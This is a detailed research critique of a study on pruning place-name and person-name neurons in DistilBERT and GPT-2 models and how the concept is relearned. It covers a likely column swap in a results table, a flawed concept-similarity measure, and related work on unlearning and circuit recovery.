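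Even the corrected percentages do not isolate the effect of retraining. The first ranking includes every neuron, while the second includes only the half that had responded least to place names. Some of these remaining neurons must have ranked above others before pruning, so the layers containing them would have an advantage in the second ranking even without relearning. The right baseline would be a ranking of the same neurons by their activations in the intact model.

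The five neurons that Lo and colleagues list as most salient after two epochs of retraining are also in the later layers. Numbering 768 neurons per layer puts neuron 4606 in layer 5 and neurons 4867, 4976, 4983 and 5134 in layer 6. Their responses had changed considerably. Before pruning, the top tokens for neuron 4606 were "106", "Homer", "39", "Says" and "57". After retraining, they were "Aires", "Civic", "Lumpur", "Clara" and "Hampshire". Neurons near the end of the network, where the concept of place names was already concentrated, had come to respond strongly to it.

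The person-name experiment had a similar result. Even after a correction for pruned neurons filling the bottom half of the ranking, layer 6's average saliency rose from 0.610 to 0.744, while layer 5's rose only from 0.559 to 0.594. If anything, the response to person names became more concentrated in the last layer.

As direct evidence that the middle layers had gained the concept, Lo and colleagues sampled four neurons from each layer of the retrained DistilBERT and listed each neuron's top token. In layers 3 and 4, these tokens included "Durham", "Quincy" and "Fulham". However, the paper includes no comparable sample from the intact model, which may already have had similar neurons in those layers.

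### A likely column swap in the DistilGPT2 results

The layer results for DistilGPT2 have a more basic problem. The two experiments on this model started from the same fine-tuning procedure, so the intact models should look alike, but they differ in the results as printed in the January 2024 preprint.

| Layer | Random cut: intact | Random cut: retrained | Place-name cut: "intact" | Place-name cut: "retrained" |
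|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input vectors) | 0.1% | 3.3% | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 5.9% | 15.8% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 17.8% | 14.1% | 14.9% | 17.7% |
| 3 | 19.3% | 15.6% | 13.7% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 19.3% | 17.5% | 14.2% | 19.7% |
| 5 | 21.0% | 15.3% | 14.5% | 20.7% |
| 6 | 7.0% | 28.3% | 25.8% | 7.8% |

The last layer of the intact model has 7.0% of the salient neurons in one experiment and 25.8% in the other. But the "retrained" column for the place-name cut is within one percentage point of the intact column for the random cut in every layer. The simplest explanation is that someone swapped the intact and retrained columns for the place-name cut.

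The unrounded percentages support this. For the random cut, every figure in the intact column corresponds to a whole number of neurons out of 2,700, and every figure in the retrained column to a whole number out of 1,300. These totals fit the models' sizes, because the intact model has 5,376 neurons, the pruned model has half as many, and about half of the neurons in each count as salient. For the place-name cut, the totals are reversed, with 1,300 in the column labelled intact and 2,700 in the column labelled retrained. In the GPT-2 results, the intact column again has the larger total, 4,600 compared with 2,300.

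The printed order also leads to an impossible result if the pruned neurons stayed pruned. The place-name pruning would have left only about 73 of the last layer's 768 neurons, but the "retrained" column implies that 210 neurons in that layer were salient. Lo and colleagues also report that the average saliency of layer 6 increased after retraining, which is hard to reconcile with a fall in its share from 25.8% to 7.8%.

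If the columns are swapped, the last layer's share rises from 7.8% to 25.8%, while the shares of layers 2 to 5 fall. This is the opposite of the claimed move to earlier layers. Adjusting for the number of surviving neurons makes the change smaller but does not reverse it. The percentage of salient neurons rises by about 3 to 5 points in layers 1 to 3, 9 points in layer 4, 18 points in layer 5 and 33 points in layer 6.

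The correction also weakens the contrast with random pruning. Lo and colleagues say that the early and middle layers capture the concept less strongly after random pruning, and take this as a sign that removing concept neurons has a special effect. In the corrected figures, the last layer gains the most in both experiments, 18 points after place-name pruning and 21 after random pruning. Layer 1 still differs, keeping its share after place-name pruning but losing more than half of it after random pruning.

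The last layer's share of GPT-2's salient neurons also rose, from 0.8% to 11.2%. This may be because the last layer of a GPT model initially helps predict the next token, and fine-tuning gradually adapts it to label the current one. If so, more training would make the layer respond more to place names even without pruning. Training an unpruned model for eight more epochs would test this.

Lo and colleagues describe the concept in GPT-2 as spread fairly evenly across the layers after retraining. The layers do have similar shares of the salient neurons, but pruning had removed more neurons from the later layers. The percentage of surviving neurons that were salient ranges from under 30% in layer 1 to more than 70% in layer 11, then drops to about 35% in layer 12.

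The corrected columns may also help explain why the random cut did more harm in DistilGPT2. The random cut removed about half of the input vectors' 768 coordinates, and every later layer depends on those vectors, while the place-name cut removed hardly any. In DistilBERT, the place-name cut removed about 330 coordinates of the input vectors and 594 of the 768 coordinates that feed the final classifier. The difference between the mild drop in DistilGPT2 and the collapse in DistilBERT may therefore depend more on where the cuts fell than on how much each model relied on its place-name neurons. A random control that removed the same number of neurons from each layer as the place-name cut would test this.

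### Whether a concept can be removed permanently

Lo and colleagues conclude that it is hard to remove a concept permanently. They suggest that developers may have to keep editing a model while they retrain it, so that earlier layers do not pick the concept up again. Two of them later sought funding to show that unlearning in general "does not work effectively" (Lo and Barez, 2024, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Unlearning Techniques*). They planned to test methods such as gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the material it should forget, and acknowledged that other methods might behave differently from pruning.

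The pruning experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a model can relearn to label a concept if someone prunes the neurons that respond to it and then trains the model on thousands of labelled examples. This is a limitation for a developer who releases a pruned model's weights, because users can retrain it. But the same data would teach the task to a model that had never learned it, as DistilBERT's original fine-tuning shows. Relearning is evidence that the removal failed if it takes less data or training than learning for the first time, or if the ability returns without any examples of the removed material. Lo and colleagues did not test for either.

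The experiment is also a poor model of removing a single unwanted ability, because the DistilBERT that relearned place names had also lost the ability to label any other kind of name. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* argues that unlearning research often relies on a weaker form of the idea that a model stores its capabilities in separate, removable pieces. Pruning half of the network was unlikely to isolate one such piece. A stronger test would prune a much smaller part of the network, so that the model lost the ability to label place names but could still label people and organisations, and then measure how much training it took to relearn place names.

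## Concept similarity and the claim that some neurons are primed to take over

Lo and colleagues argue that the neurons that relearned place names were "primed" to do so because they already responded to similar words. If this is right, an engineer could inspect a model before pruning it and predict where the concept will come back. The evidence is a concept similarity score, which compares the words a neuron responded to before pruning with those it responds to after retraining.

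### How the score works

Lo and colleagues summarise each neuron by its five highest-activating tokens, which they list once for the intact model and again for the retrained one. They convert the tokens to vectors with Word2Vec, a method from 2013 that gives every word a fixed vector and places words from similar contexts close together. Then they average the vectors in each list. If b is the average before pruning and a is the average after retraining,

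concept similarity = (b · a) / (|b| × |a|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two averages. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Lo and colleagues treat a score above 0.5 as a sign of a meaningful relationship.

Word2Vec vectors usually contain 300 numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let every place name have the vector (1, 0) and every other word the vector (0, 1). A neuron with two place names among its five tokens then has the average vector (0.4, 0.6). The table gives the scores of four invented neurons.

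| Neuron | Place names before | Place names after | b | a | Concept similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.74 |
| Q | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.55 |
| R | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| S | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Neuron P fits the idea of priming. Neuron Q had no place names on its first list, but it also passes the threshold because two of its later tokens are still ordinary words. Neuron S never responds to place names, yet it gets the highest possible score.

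### Neurons 4148 and 4606

The main example in the paper is neuron 4148, in layer 5 of DistilBERT.

| Stage | Five highest-activating tokens |
|---|---|
| Intact | 1970, Bronze, Administrative, Thoroughbred, Egyptian |
| 2 epochs of retraining | Palestinian, Maltese, Egyptian, Venezuelan, Damascus |
| 4 epochs | Maltese, Palestinian, Nuremberg, Egyptian, Nordic |
| 6 epochs | Maltese, Nuremberg, Malaysian, Nordic, Palestinian |
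| 8 epochs | Maltese, Malaysian, Bronze, Egyptian, Nordic |

Lo and colleagues conclude that the neuron gained the pruned concept, citing "Maltese" and "Malaysian", and kept part of its old one, citing "Bronze" and "Egyptian". The tokens clearly shift toward geography, but none of the final five is a place name. Most are adjectives of nationality or region, which CoNLL-2003 labels as miscellaneous names. BERT ConceptNet also has labels for origin that are separate from its label for locations. The only place names in the table, "Damascus" and "Nuremberg", are gone from the final list.

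"Egyptian" is the only sign of priming, since it was on the list before pruning and resembles the words added later. "Bronze" is weaker evidence that an old concept persisted. It was missing after two, four and six epochs and reappeared after eight, when the tokens in third, fourth and fifth place scored 0.934, 0.929 and 0.929. With scores this close, a tiny change in activation can alter the list.

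Neuron 4606, whose top tokens changed from numbers and unrelated words to parts of place names, shows no evident priming. The other four neurons that Lo and colleagues list as most salient after two epochs are similar:

| Neuron | Tokens in the intact model | Tokens after 2 epochs of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 4983 | Wilcox, Clintons, Navarro, Peterson, Wallis | Straits, Town, Congo, Delhi, Hague |
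| 4867 | M20, Laws, Nafta, Flight, WTO | Ghana, Normandy, Thousand, Troy, Holiday |
| 4976 | Workers, BioDefense, Regenerative, Sodra, Regeneration | Buckinghamshire, Dove, Manitoba, Griffith, Middlesex |
| 5134 | Everest, Odd, Grey, Trappist, Achievement | Cricket, Northridge, Cornwall, Madero, Scotia |

Of the 25 earlier tokens for these five neurons, "Everest" is the only clear place name, and no token appears on both of a neuron's lists. One could count neuron 4983 as primed in a looser sense, because surnames are also proper names and many double as place names. The earlier tokens for the other four neurons give little reason to expect them to respond to places, even though the priming hypothesis should fit the most salient neurons best.

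### The priming argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The neurons with high saliency after retraining are the ones that took over the concept.
2. Those neurons have high concept similarity.
3. A neuron with high concept similarity used to respond to something close to the pruned concept.

It follows that the concept moved to neurons that were already close to it.

The first premise is untested, because Lo and colleagues did not ablate the salient neurons. Even if it were true, the argument would still fail at the last premise. Concept similarity compares a neuron with its own earlier state, not with place names, so neuron S in the invented example scores 1 because it did not change.

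The inference works better for neurons whose later tokens are clearly place names. If the later list is close to the average place name and the earlier list is close to the later one, the two angles limit how far the earlier list can be from place names. If both cosines are 0.5, each angle is 60 degrees, and the earlier list could be up to 120 degrees from place names, which is a cosine of −0.5. To guarantee that the earlier list has a cosine of at least 0.5 with place names, the two angles must add up to 60 degrees or less. If they are equal, each can be at most 30 degrees, which means a cosine of at least 0.87.

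Another problem is that the scores may describe the pruned neurons themselves, as the paper's pseudocode implies. Lo and colleagues selected those neurons for their response to place names, so finding that they had previously responded to something similar would not show whether neurons are primed to take over.

### The missing chance baseline

A threshold of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how two unrelated lists would score, and that score need not be 0. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the word vectors in every set they tested share a large common component. In the Word2Vec set trained on Google News, the vectors have an average length of 2.04, and their mean has a length of 0.69.

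Averaging several words makes this worse, because the common component stays the same size while the differences between words partly cancel. If M is the length of the mean vector, L is the typical length of a word vector and n is the number of randomly chosen words in each list, the expected similarity is roughly

M² / (M² + (L² − M²)/n)

For the Google News vectors, this gives 0.11 for two single words and 0.39 for two lists of five words. Mu and Viswanath also trained vectors on Wikipedia with skip-gram, one of the two Word2Vec training methods. For these vectors, M = 1.25 and L = 2.32, so two random lists of five would score about 0.67 and pass the threshold.

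Lo and colleagues do not say which vectors they used. In one of their experiments a whole layer averaged about 0.04, which suggests that unrelated lists score lower with their vectors and tokens than this estimate implies. The estimate also weights every word in the vocabulary equally, and the tokens on these lists may not be typical. Pairing each neuron's earlier list with the later list of another neuron in the same layer would give a safer baseline. Subtracting the mean vector from every word vector first, as Mu and Viswanath recommend, would remove most of the common component.

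The experiment also needs a baseline for how much neurons' top tokens change without pruning. Most neurons in an unpruned model would presumably keep similar top tokens through eight more epochs of training. High similarity after pruning is informative only if it exceeds the similarity in an unpruned model, or if it is higher in the neurons that took over than in those that did not.

### What five tokens can miss

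The phrase "highest-activating tokens" is slightly misleading. NeuroX's current code measures how many standard deviations each activation lies from the neuron's average, drops the sign, and averages the result over all occurrences of a word. A word that lowers the neuron's activation therefore ranks as high as one that raises it by the same amount. If Lo and colleagues used this version, a neuron could reverse its response to every token on its list and still have a concept similarity of 1.

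Averaging by word also favors rare words. A word that occurs once, 4 standard deviations from the average, outranks a word that occurs 200 times at an average distance of 3. Lo and colleagues used only the first 5,000 lines of annotated sentences, so many words probably occurred only a few times. Averaging also removes context. "Quincy", a top token in layer 4, can be a city or a person's name, and the list does not show which use the neuron responded to.

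NeuroX then divides all the scores by the largest, so the top word always scores 1.0. Scores can therefore be compared within a stage but not between stages. Lo and colleagues conclude from the new tokens' higher scores that neuron 4148 ended up representing the new concept more strongly than the old one. At eight epochs, however, "Malaysian" scored 0.944, "Bronze" 0.934, and "Egyptian" and "Nordic" both 0.929.

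Even a coherent list can give the wrong impression of a neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined coordinates of the last layer's output in BERT-base, the same kind of neuron that Lo and colleagues appear to have pruned. Neuron 221's top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia were about events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of bags and pockets. The neurons in the study had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

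Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked at random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all the coordinates. Both annotators saw a pattern in the top ten sentences for 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions, but in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. A meaningful list is therefore weak evidence that the individual neuron is a meaningful unit. Lo and colleagues used the same kind of text before and after pruning, so a change of dataset can't explain the changes in their lists. But the lists may describe how the neurons respond to that text, not to place names in general.

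A neuron's strongest responses can also differ in kind from its ordinary ones. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron in Llama-3.2-3B that responded to science and technology news with middling activations. Texts at the upper end of its range mixed technology with business, and those at the lower end mixed it with sport and world news, so a list of tokens with extreme activations would miss the neuron's main topic.

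### What the similarity scores show

Lo and colleagues plotted saliency against similarity for neurons in the DistilBERT model that had relearned place names, and found that most were above 0.5 on both scales. The plot for person names looked much the same. The high saliency is automatic, because pruned neurons fill the bottom of the ranking and push the remaining neurons above 0.5. The high similarity may only mean that most neurons did not change much.

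One observation in the person-name plot does support priming. All the neurons with negative similarity had low saliency, so the neurons whose top tokens changed most had not come to respond strongly to person names. Lo and colleagues give no correlation coefficient for either plot.

In DistilGPT2, most neurons also had similarity scores above 0.5, but this was true regardless of their saliency. If neurons that responded weakly to place names kept their old concepts to the same degree as those that responded strongly, similarity does not distinguish the neurons that took over from the rest.

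The layer averages from the person-name experiment point against priming.

| Layer | Mean similarity after 2 epochs | Mean similarity after 8 epochs | Mean saliency after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input vectors) | 0.925 | 0.925 | not given |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.557 | not given |
| 2 | 0.430 | 0.444 | not given |
| 3 | 0.326 | 0.344 | 0.759 |
| 4 | 0.186 | 0.209 | 0.797 |
| 5 | 0.086 | 0.107 | 0.797 |
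| 6 | 0.040 | 0.043 | 0.872 |

Similarity fell with each layer and was lowest in layer 6, which responded most strongly to person names. According to the paper's caption, similarity is highest in the middle layers, but the numbers peak in layer 0. The neurons that gained the most prominent response to person names were mostly in layers whose top tokens had changed almost completely.

This pattern probably has more to do with depth than with person names. The input vectors do not depend on any other layer, so they change little, while later layers are also affected by changes in the layers before them. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) reports a similar decline in an unpruned image model. After the model was fine-tuned to recognise individual animals, the cosine between the old and new directions encoding an animal's sex was about 0.95 in the first layer but 0.25 in the last.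 A fair test of priming would therefore compare neurons within the same layer. Even if the whole layer changed, the neurons that took over could have changed less than their neighbours.

The table is also hard to reconcile with the scatter plots. With each layer weighted equally, the table's seven averages after eight epochs have a standard deviation of 0.28, but Lo and colleagues give a standard deviation of only 0.199 for the similarity of individual neurons in the plots. Five of the seven averages are below 0.5, but the plots show most neurons above 0.5. The plots and the table may cover different sets of neurons.

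Lo and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion of limitations than in their abstract. They write that "the precise relationship between the two factors is not clear" and note the wide spread of both scores. They still maintain that pruned concepts tend to move to neurons that previously captured similar ones. The DistilBERT plots are consistent with that claim, but they would also be consistent with most neurons not having changed.

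### Whether retraining makes neurons polysemantic

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Lo and colleagues argue that neurons become polysemantic after retraining because they respond to both the relearned concept and their old one. They write in the preprint that their findings "demonstrate" that neurons can do this, but in their abstract published in August 2024 they write only that the findings suggest it.

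Their other example, besides neuron 4148, is neuron 2405 in the person-name experiment. Its top tokens were "exist", "investment", "halt", "substitution" and "dog" in the intact model, and "exist", "Las", "Hoover", "Spencer" and "es" after eight epochs. The later list keeps "exist" and adds the names "Hoover" and "Spencer", so it does look like a blend.

But both neurons' token lists were already mixed before pruning. Neuron 4148 responded to a year, a metal, a breed of horse, an administrative term and a nationality. After retraining, four of its five tokens were geographical adjectives. Judged by their token lists, both neuron 4148 and neuron 4606 became less polysemantic after retraining.

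Haider and colleagues provide part of the missing baseline. They studied unpruned versions of BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, treating each coordinate of a layer's output as a neuron, and found that neurons salient for one concept were often salient for others. In GPT-2, the top 30% of neurons for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% expected for two random selections of that size. This figure probably overstates polysemanticity, because they ranked neurons by the size of their activations on each class. A neuron with large activations on every text would be salient for both classes without distinguishing between them.

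The baseline may also depend on model size. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) predicts that neurons with counterparts in independently trained models become more selective as models grow, while the others remain polysemantic. A before-and-after comparison therefore has to use the same model. One could count how many BERT ConceptNet concepts each surviving neuron distinguishes before pruning and after retraining, then repeat the count in an unpruned model given the same extra training. An increase only in the pruned model would support the claim.

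### Better tests of priming

The simplest improvement is to measure each neuron's earlier similarity to the pruned concept itself. In the invented example, the average place name is (1, 0). The cosine with that average is 0.55 for neuron P's earlier list and 0 for neuron Q's, so this measure separates the primed neuron from the unprimed one.

Using activations on all tokens instead of the top tokens would be better still. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring how well a concept describes a neuron. In one check they deleted half of the concept's labels at random, and in another they added extra labels. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five scores passed, including the correlation between a neuron's activation and the concept's labels.

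Scores based only on strongly activating inputs failed. If a neuron responds to cats and dogs, all of its top images fit both "pet" and "animal". The difference between average activations also failed. With two labels, Lo and colleagues' saliency is the absolute value of that difference. Suppose a neuron averages 4 on 1,000 place names and 1 on 99,000 other tokens, a difference of 3. If half of the place names lose their label, the labelled ones still average about 4 and the rest now average 1.015, so the difference only falls to 2.985 even though half of the concept is missing.

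Correlation can also compare neurons with each other. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, recorded activations on 5 million tokens in five separately trained copies of GPT-2 small. For each neuron, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in another copy, then subtracted the best correlation available after randomly mixing that copy's neurons within each layer. Concept similarity has no such chance baseline. By their main criterion, between 5% and 6% of neurons had a counterpart late in training, and over 80% of those that met the criterion at one checkpoint still met it at the next.

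The same calculation could compare a surviving neuron in the retrained DistilBERT with a pruned neuron in the intact model. If their correlation was already high before pruning, the surviving neuron was redundant with the pruned one. If it rose only during retraining, the surviving neuron acquired a similar response. Unlike concept similarity, this measure would not give a neuron a higher score for staying the same.

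However, a layer can change the direction in which it encodes a concept without losing the concept. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* therefore measures cosine similarity and also tests whether a probe trained on one version of the model still works on the other. The results suggest that fine-tuning mostly preserved the concepts except near the output. By analogy, low similarity in DistilBERT's last layer does not prove that the layer as a whole lost what it had encoded.

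None of these measures shows that a neuron has taken over a pruned neuron's function. Researchers can test this by swapping parts between two versions of a model. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copied the weights of one attention head or MLP hidden unit at a time from an instruction-tuned Llama model into its base version, then measured how much of an internal signal for following the instruction returned. Copying activations instead of weights identified quite different components.

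On a task that required answers in capital letters, copying activations identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers. Ablating those heads did serious harm, but restoring them alone brought back little of the behavior, so they seem to pass on a signal that other components create. Copying weights identified hidden units in early layers, and these restored much more of the behavior. Sun and colleagues found that these units produced it collectively, with no single unit accounting for it.

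The pruned DistilBERT before and after retraining is a similar pair of models. Copying a candidate group's retrained weights into the version that has not been retrained would test whether that group is enough to bring place names back. The weights to copy are harder to define for coordinates of a layer's output than for hidden units, because many components write to each coordinate. The test would need a manageable amount of compute in such a small model. Testing every hidden unit in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters took Sun and colleagues about 25 hours per task. A gradient approximation took six seconds and found 80% of the same top 1,000 units, but the overlap fell to 49% in a model with 13 billion parameters.

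## Whether retraining restores the old mechanism or builds a new one

When a damaged model regains an ability through retraining, its original components may have resumed their old roles, or the model may now reach the same answers in another way. If the old mechanism has returned, what researchers learned from the intact model still applies, and cutting the same components again should remove the ability. Otherwise, researchers have to find the new mechanism before they know which components to cut.

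A pruned model's recovered score can't show whether retraining restored the old mechanism or built a new one. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that after a short round of retraining, models that had lost a random quarter of their layers performed about as well as models that had lost a carefully chosen quarter.

### Four ways to compare mechanisms

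Researchers can compare the recovered model with the intact one by checking which components the task needs, what those components attend to or output, how similar the weights are, and what happens when they ablate the same parts. These tests can disagree, even in a network with two units whose score for an input x is

score = v_A · w_A · x + v_B · w_B · x

In the intact network, unit A performs the function alone. The table shows three possible results of deleting A and retraining the network, with x = 1 for a place name.

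| | w_A, v_A | w_B, v_B | Score | Score with A cut | Cosine with intact weights | Score halfway to intact weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A regrows | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A regrows, rescaled | 2, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 | 1.13 |
| B takes over | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Cutting A again shows whether the network still depends on it. The weights are less direct evidence, because the rescaled A does the same job as before with different weight values.

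The last column is a simple version of a test in which researchers average the weights of two models in varying proportions and measure performance along the path from one model to the other. If performance drops partway, the two models arrange their weights differently. *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (2020) applied this test to "lottery tickets", which are pruned networks that researchers reset to early weights and train again. The path from these networks to the original pruned solution was smooth, but the path from networks with the same connections and fresh random weights was not. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) found that most models that had "unlearned" some data had no smooth path to a model retrained from scratch, even when the two performed about equally well.

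Any of these comparisons also needs an undamaged model as a baseline, because components change roles during ordinary training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that two heads in layer 15 of Pythia-1B at first carried most of the information for subject-verb agreement, but a head in layer 13 later became the most important. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that, in three models, the early set of heads that continue repeated sequences overlapped the final set by only about a third. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) also describes heads that lose their roles while the model's performance holds steady. A different set of heads after retraining is therefore not necessarily a response to damage. However, these changes occurred over a full pretraining run, and a few epochs of fine-tuning may cause much less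 turnover.

### Corrupted circuits that return

The clearest case of an old mechanism returning comes from a model that was corrupted rather than pruned. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small on wrong answers to the indirect object task, in which attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. One dataset ended each sentence with a random name, and another repeated the subject, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". The researchers removed no components and report no frozen weights, so every part of the model could apparently change.

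After five epochs of training on the repeated-subject data, the right name's average lead over the wrong one fell from 3.55 to −11.06. The name mover L9H9 (head 9 of layer 9) raised the repeated name's logit and lowered the right name's. Chhabra and colleagues then retrained the corrupted models on correct sentences for three to five epochs. L9H9 again attended to the right name and copied it, more strongly than in the original model. They traced the circuit, the set of components that performs the task, by swapping signals between inputs and knocking out heads. The recovered circuits resembled the original one and, when run on their own, reproduced about 95% of the recovered models' performance.

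These circuits also contained some new heads, but clean training had added heads to the circuit of an uncorrupted model too. For instance, the backup name mover L10H10 became a regular name mover after three epochs, and its contribution to the correct name's logit rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Some of the new heads in the recovered models may therefore come from the clean training rather than from rerouting around the damage.

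Chhabra and colleagues repeated the experiment on the "greater-than" task, where the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1717 to the year 17" with a later year. They measured the total probability of later years minus that of earlier ones. Three epochs of training on examples completed with earlier years lowered this difference to −97%. Head L9H1 dropped out of the circuit, and the MLP in layer 9 began to favor earlier years. Three epochs of retraining on correct examples raised the difference to 94%, close to the 95% that an uncorrupted model reached after the same training. L9H1 returned to the circuit and again attended to the starting year, and the MLP again favored later years.

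The old parts probably returned because corruption had only adjusted them, leaving clean training little to undo. After three epochs of training on random names, the model still gave the right name the highest logit in one example, 21.70 against 21.40 for the runner-up. Those epochs took about 1,900 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which would move a weight by only about 0.02 even if every step went in the same direction. This explanation is an inference, because the comparison covers circuits, attention patterns and outputs but not weights.

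Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, did compare weights, in two-layer networks small enough to read directly. Each network learned to detect several combinations of inputs. They erased one combination, leaving the others intact, then trained all the weights again. To see whether retraining reversed the erasure, they computed

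parallel fraction = ‖part of d_f that lies along d₀‖ / ‖d_f‖

where d₀ is the difference between the original and erased weights and d_f is the change during retraining. The average was between 0.91 and 1.00 in every condition, including when the retraining data did not contain the erased combination. For groups of four weights, a random direction would average only about 0.42. The measure ignores the sign of the movement, so it would also be 1 if retraining pushed the weights further away, but the return of the erased ability makes a reversal more likely.

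They also erased a combination by training a new network to imitate the original on only the remaining combinations. The new network's weights had a cosine similarity of about 0 with the original's. When it was then trained on the full dataset, including the erased combination, detection did not reach the 80% target within 60 epochs. When it was trained on the erased combination alone, it reached the target in about 17 epochs, while networks that had kept most of their original weights took 7 to 10.

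### Repairing a deleted weight in OLMo-1B

Pruning sets weights to zero, so retraining starts without their old values. In an exploratory experiment posted on a forum, an independent researcher set a single weight of OLMo-1B to zero, and perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text rose from 17.4 to 2,884. The model had depended unusually heavily on this "super weight". *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that such weights are critical in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, but reports that zeroing the largest weights in Gemma-2-9B was harmless.

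The researcher froze the damaged model and trained only a correction to the row of the MLP's output matrix that had contained the deleted weight. After 400 steps of training to match the intact model's predictions, perplexity was 25.2, and the model had regained 92.7% of the lost log-likelihood. The correction was spread over many entries of the row, although training could have restored the deleted weight directly. Keeping only the correction's 16 largest entries made performance much worse. The correction had a cosine of 0.13 with the original row and was almost three times as long as that row.

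The researcher concluded that the model had learned a new, distributed circuit. But the cosine between the correction and the whole original row makes the repair look newer than it is, because most of that row was still in place. The original row had a length of 1.14. If the deleted weight had a size of 0.83, the largest that *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* lists for OLMo-1B, even restoring it exactly would give a cosine of only about 0.73 (0.83/1.14).

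Each row of that matrix also sets only one coordinate of the MLP's output, so the repaired signal enters the residual stream at the same coordinate as the old one and passes through the same frozen layers. Only the mixture of hidden units that produces it is new. If those units are strongly correlated on the relevant tokens, many different rows could produce nearly the same signal. Comparing the coordinate's values in the intact and repaired models would show how closely the old signal had returned. The evidence so far is one informal experiment on one weight.

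Retraining does not always repair this kind of damage. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), ablating the neurons with the largest weights reduced two image classifiers to chance accuracy, and 20 epochs of retraining did not help. When neurons in any other weight range were ablated instead, the classifiers recovered with retraining.

### Experts that cannot recover

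A mixture-of-experts model replaces each layer's MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used such a model, OLMoE, to imitate aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. OLMoE has 16 layers with 64 experts each and uses eight of them per layer for each token.

The researchers damaged one expert at a time and ranked the experts by how much performance fell on tests of grammar and meaning. In one copy of the model, they then damaged the top 10% of the experts whose loss had hurt grammar. In another copy, they damaged the top 20% of those whose loss had hurt meaning, which was also roughly 100 experts. They froze the damaged experts and retrained each copy on everyday dialogues, so any recovery had to come from other parts of the model.

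| | Intact | Damaged | Retrained | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar: accuracy | 75.4% | 57.4% | 65.4% | 44% |
| Meaning: correlation with human ratings | 0.569 | 0.089 | 0.210 | 25% |

Training on examples from the tests raised scores on held-out examples to 98.9% and 0.619, above the intact model's scores. These scores are weak evidence of recovery because the intact model had no such training.

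Wang and colleagues did not analyse which experts took over, and possibly none did. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) distinguishes silencing a unit (setting its output to zero) from scrambling it (giving it random weights). Wang and colleagues scrambled their experts, which kept adding meaningless output to the residual stream. The healthy experts could have raised the scores partly by learning to cancel this noise. Silencing the damaged experts after retraining would help to test this. If the scores stayed the same or rose, the recovery would not depend on cancelling noise.

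The paper is also unclear about which other components could be updated during retraining. One passage restricts the updates to undamaged experts, while another describes retraining all the remaining components, which would include the router. A trainable router could learn to avoid the damaged experts.

*Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) shows that a pruned model can recover without changes to its surviving experts. A coding model that kept only a quarter of its experts had a perplexity of 5.45 on code, compared with 5.38 for the intact model. Training less than 1% of the parameters, in the routing and the pathways that all tokens share, reduced the pruned model's perplexity to 4.85. The lower figure does not mean the pruned model is better than the intact one, because it had trained on the intact model's answers to similar prompts.

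### Adding back what pruning removed

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*, tried to restore the old signals without restoring the old weights. They started from a LLaMA-7B model in which Wanda had set half of the weights in every matrix to zero. They ran the same inputs through the intact and pruned models and subtracted one set of attention-head outputs from the other. For each head, they split these differences into perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on. Training then learned a vector to add to the head's output:

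c = Σ βᵢvᵢ + b

Here βᵢ is the strength of each direction and b is a freely trained vector. They applied this to 10% to 25% of the heads, chosen by a classifier that tested how useful each head's lost signal was. The pruned weights stayed at zero.

| | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 59.99% | 5.68 |
| Pruned | 54.09% | 7.26 |
| Pruned, retrained with LoRA | 56.27% | 7.09 |
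| Pruned, with lost components added | 58.83% | 6.93 |

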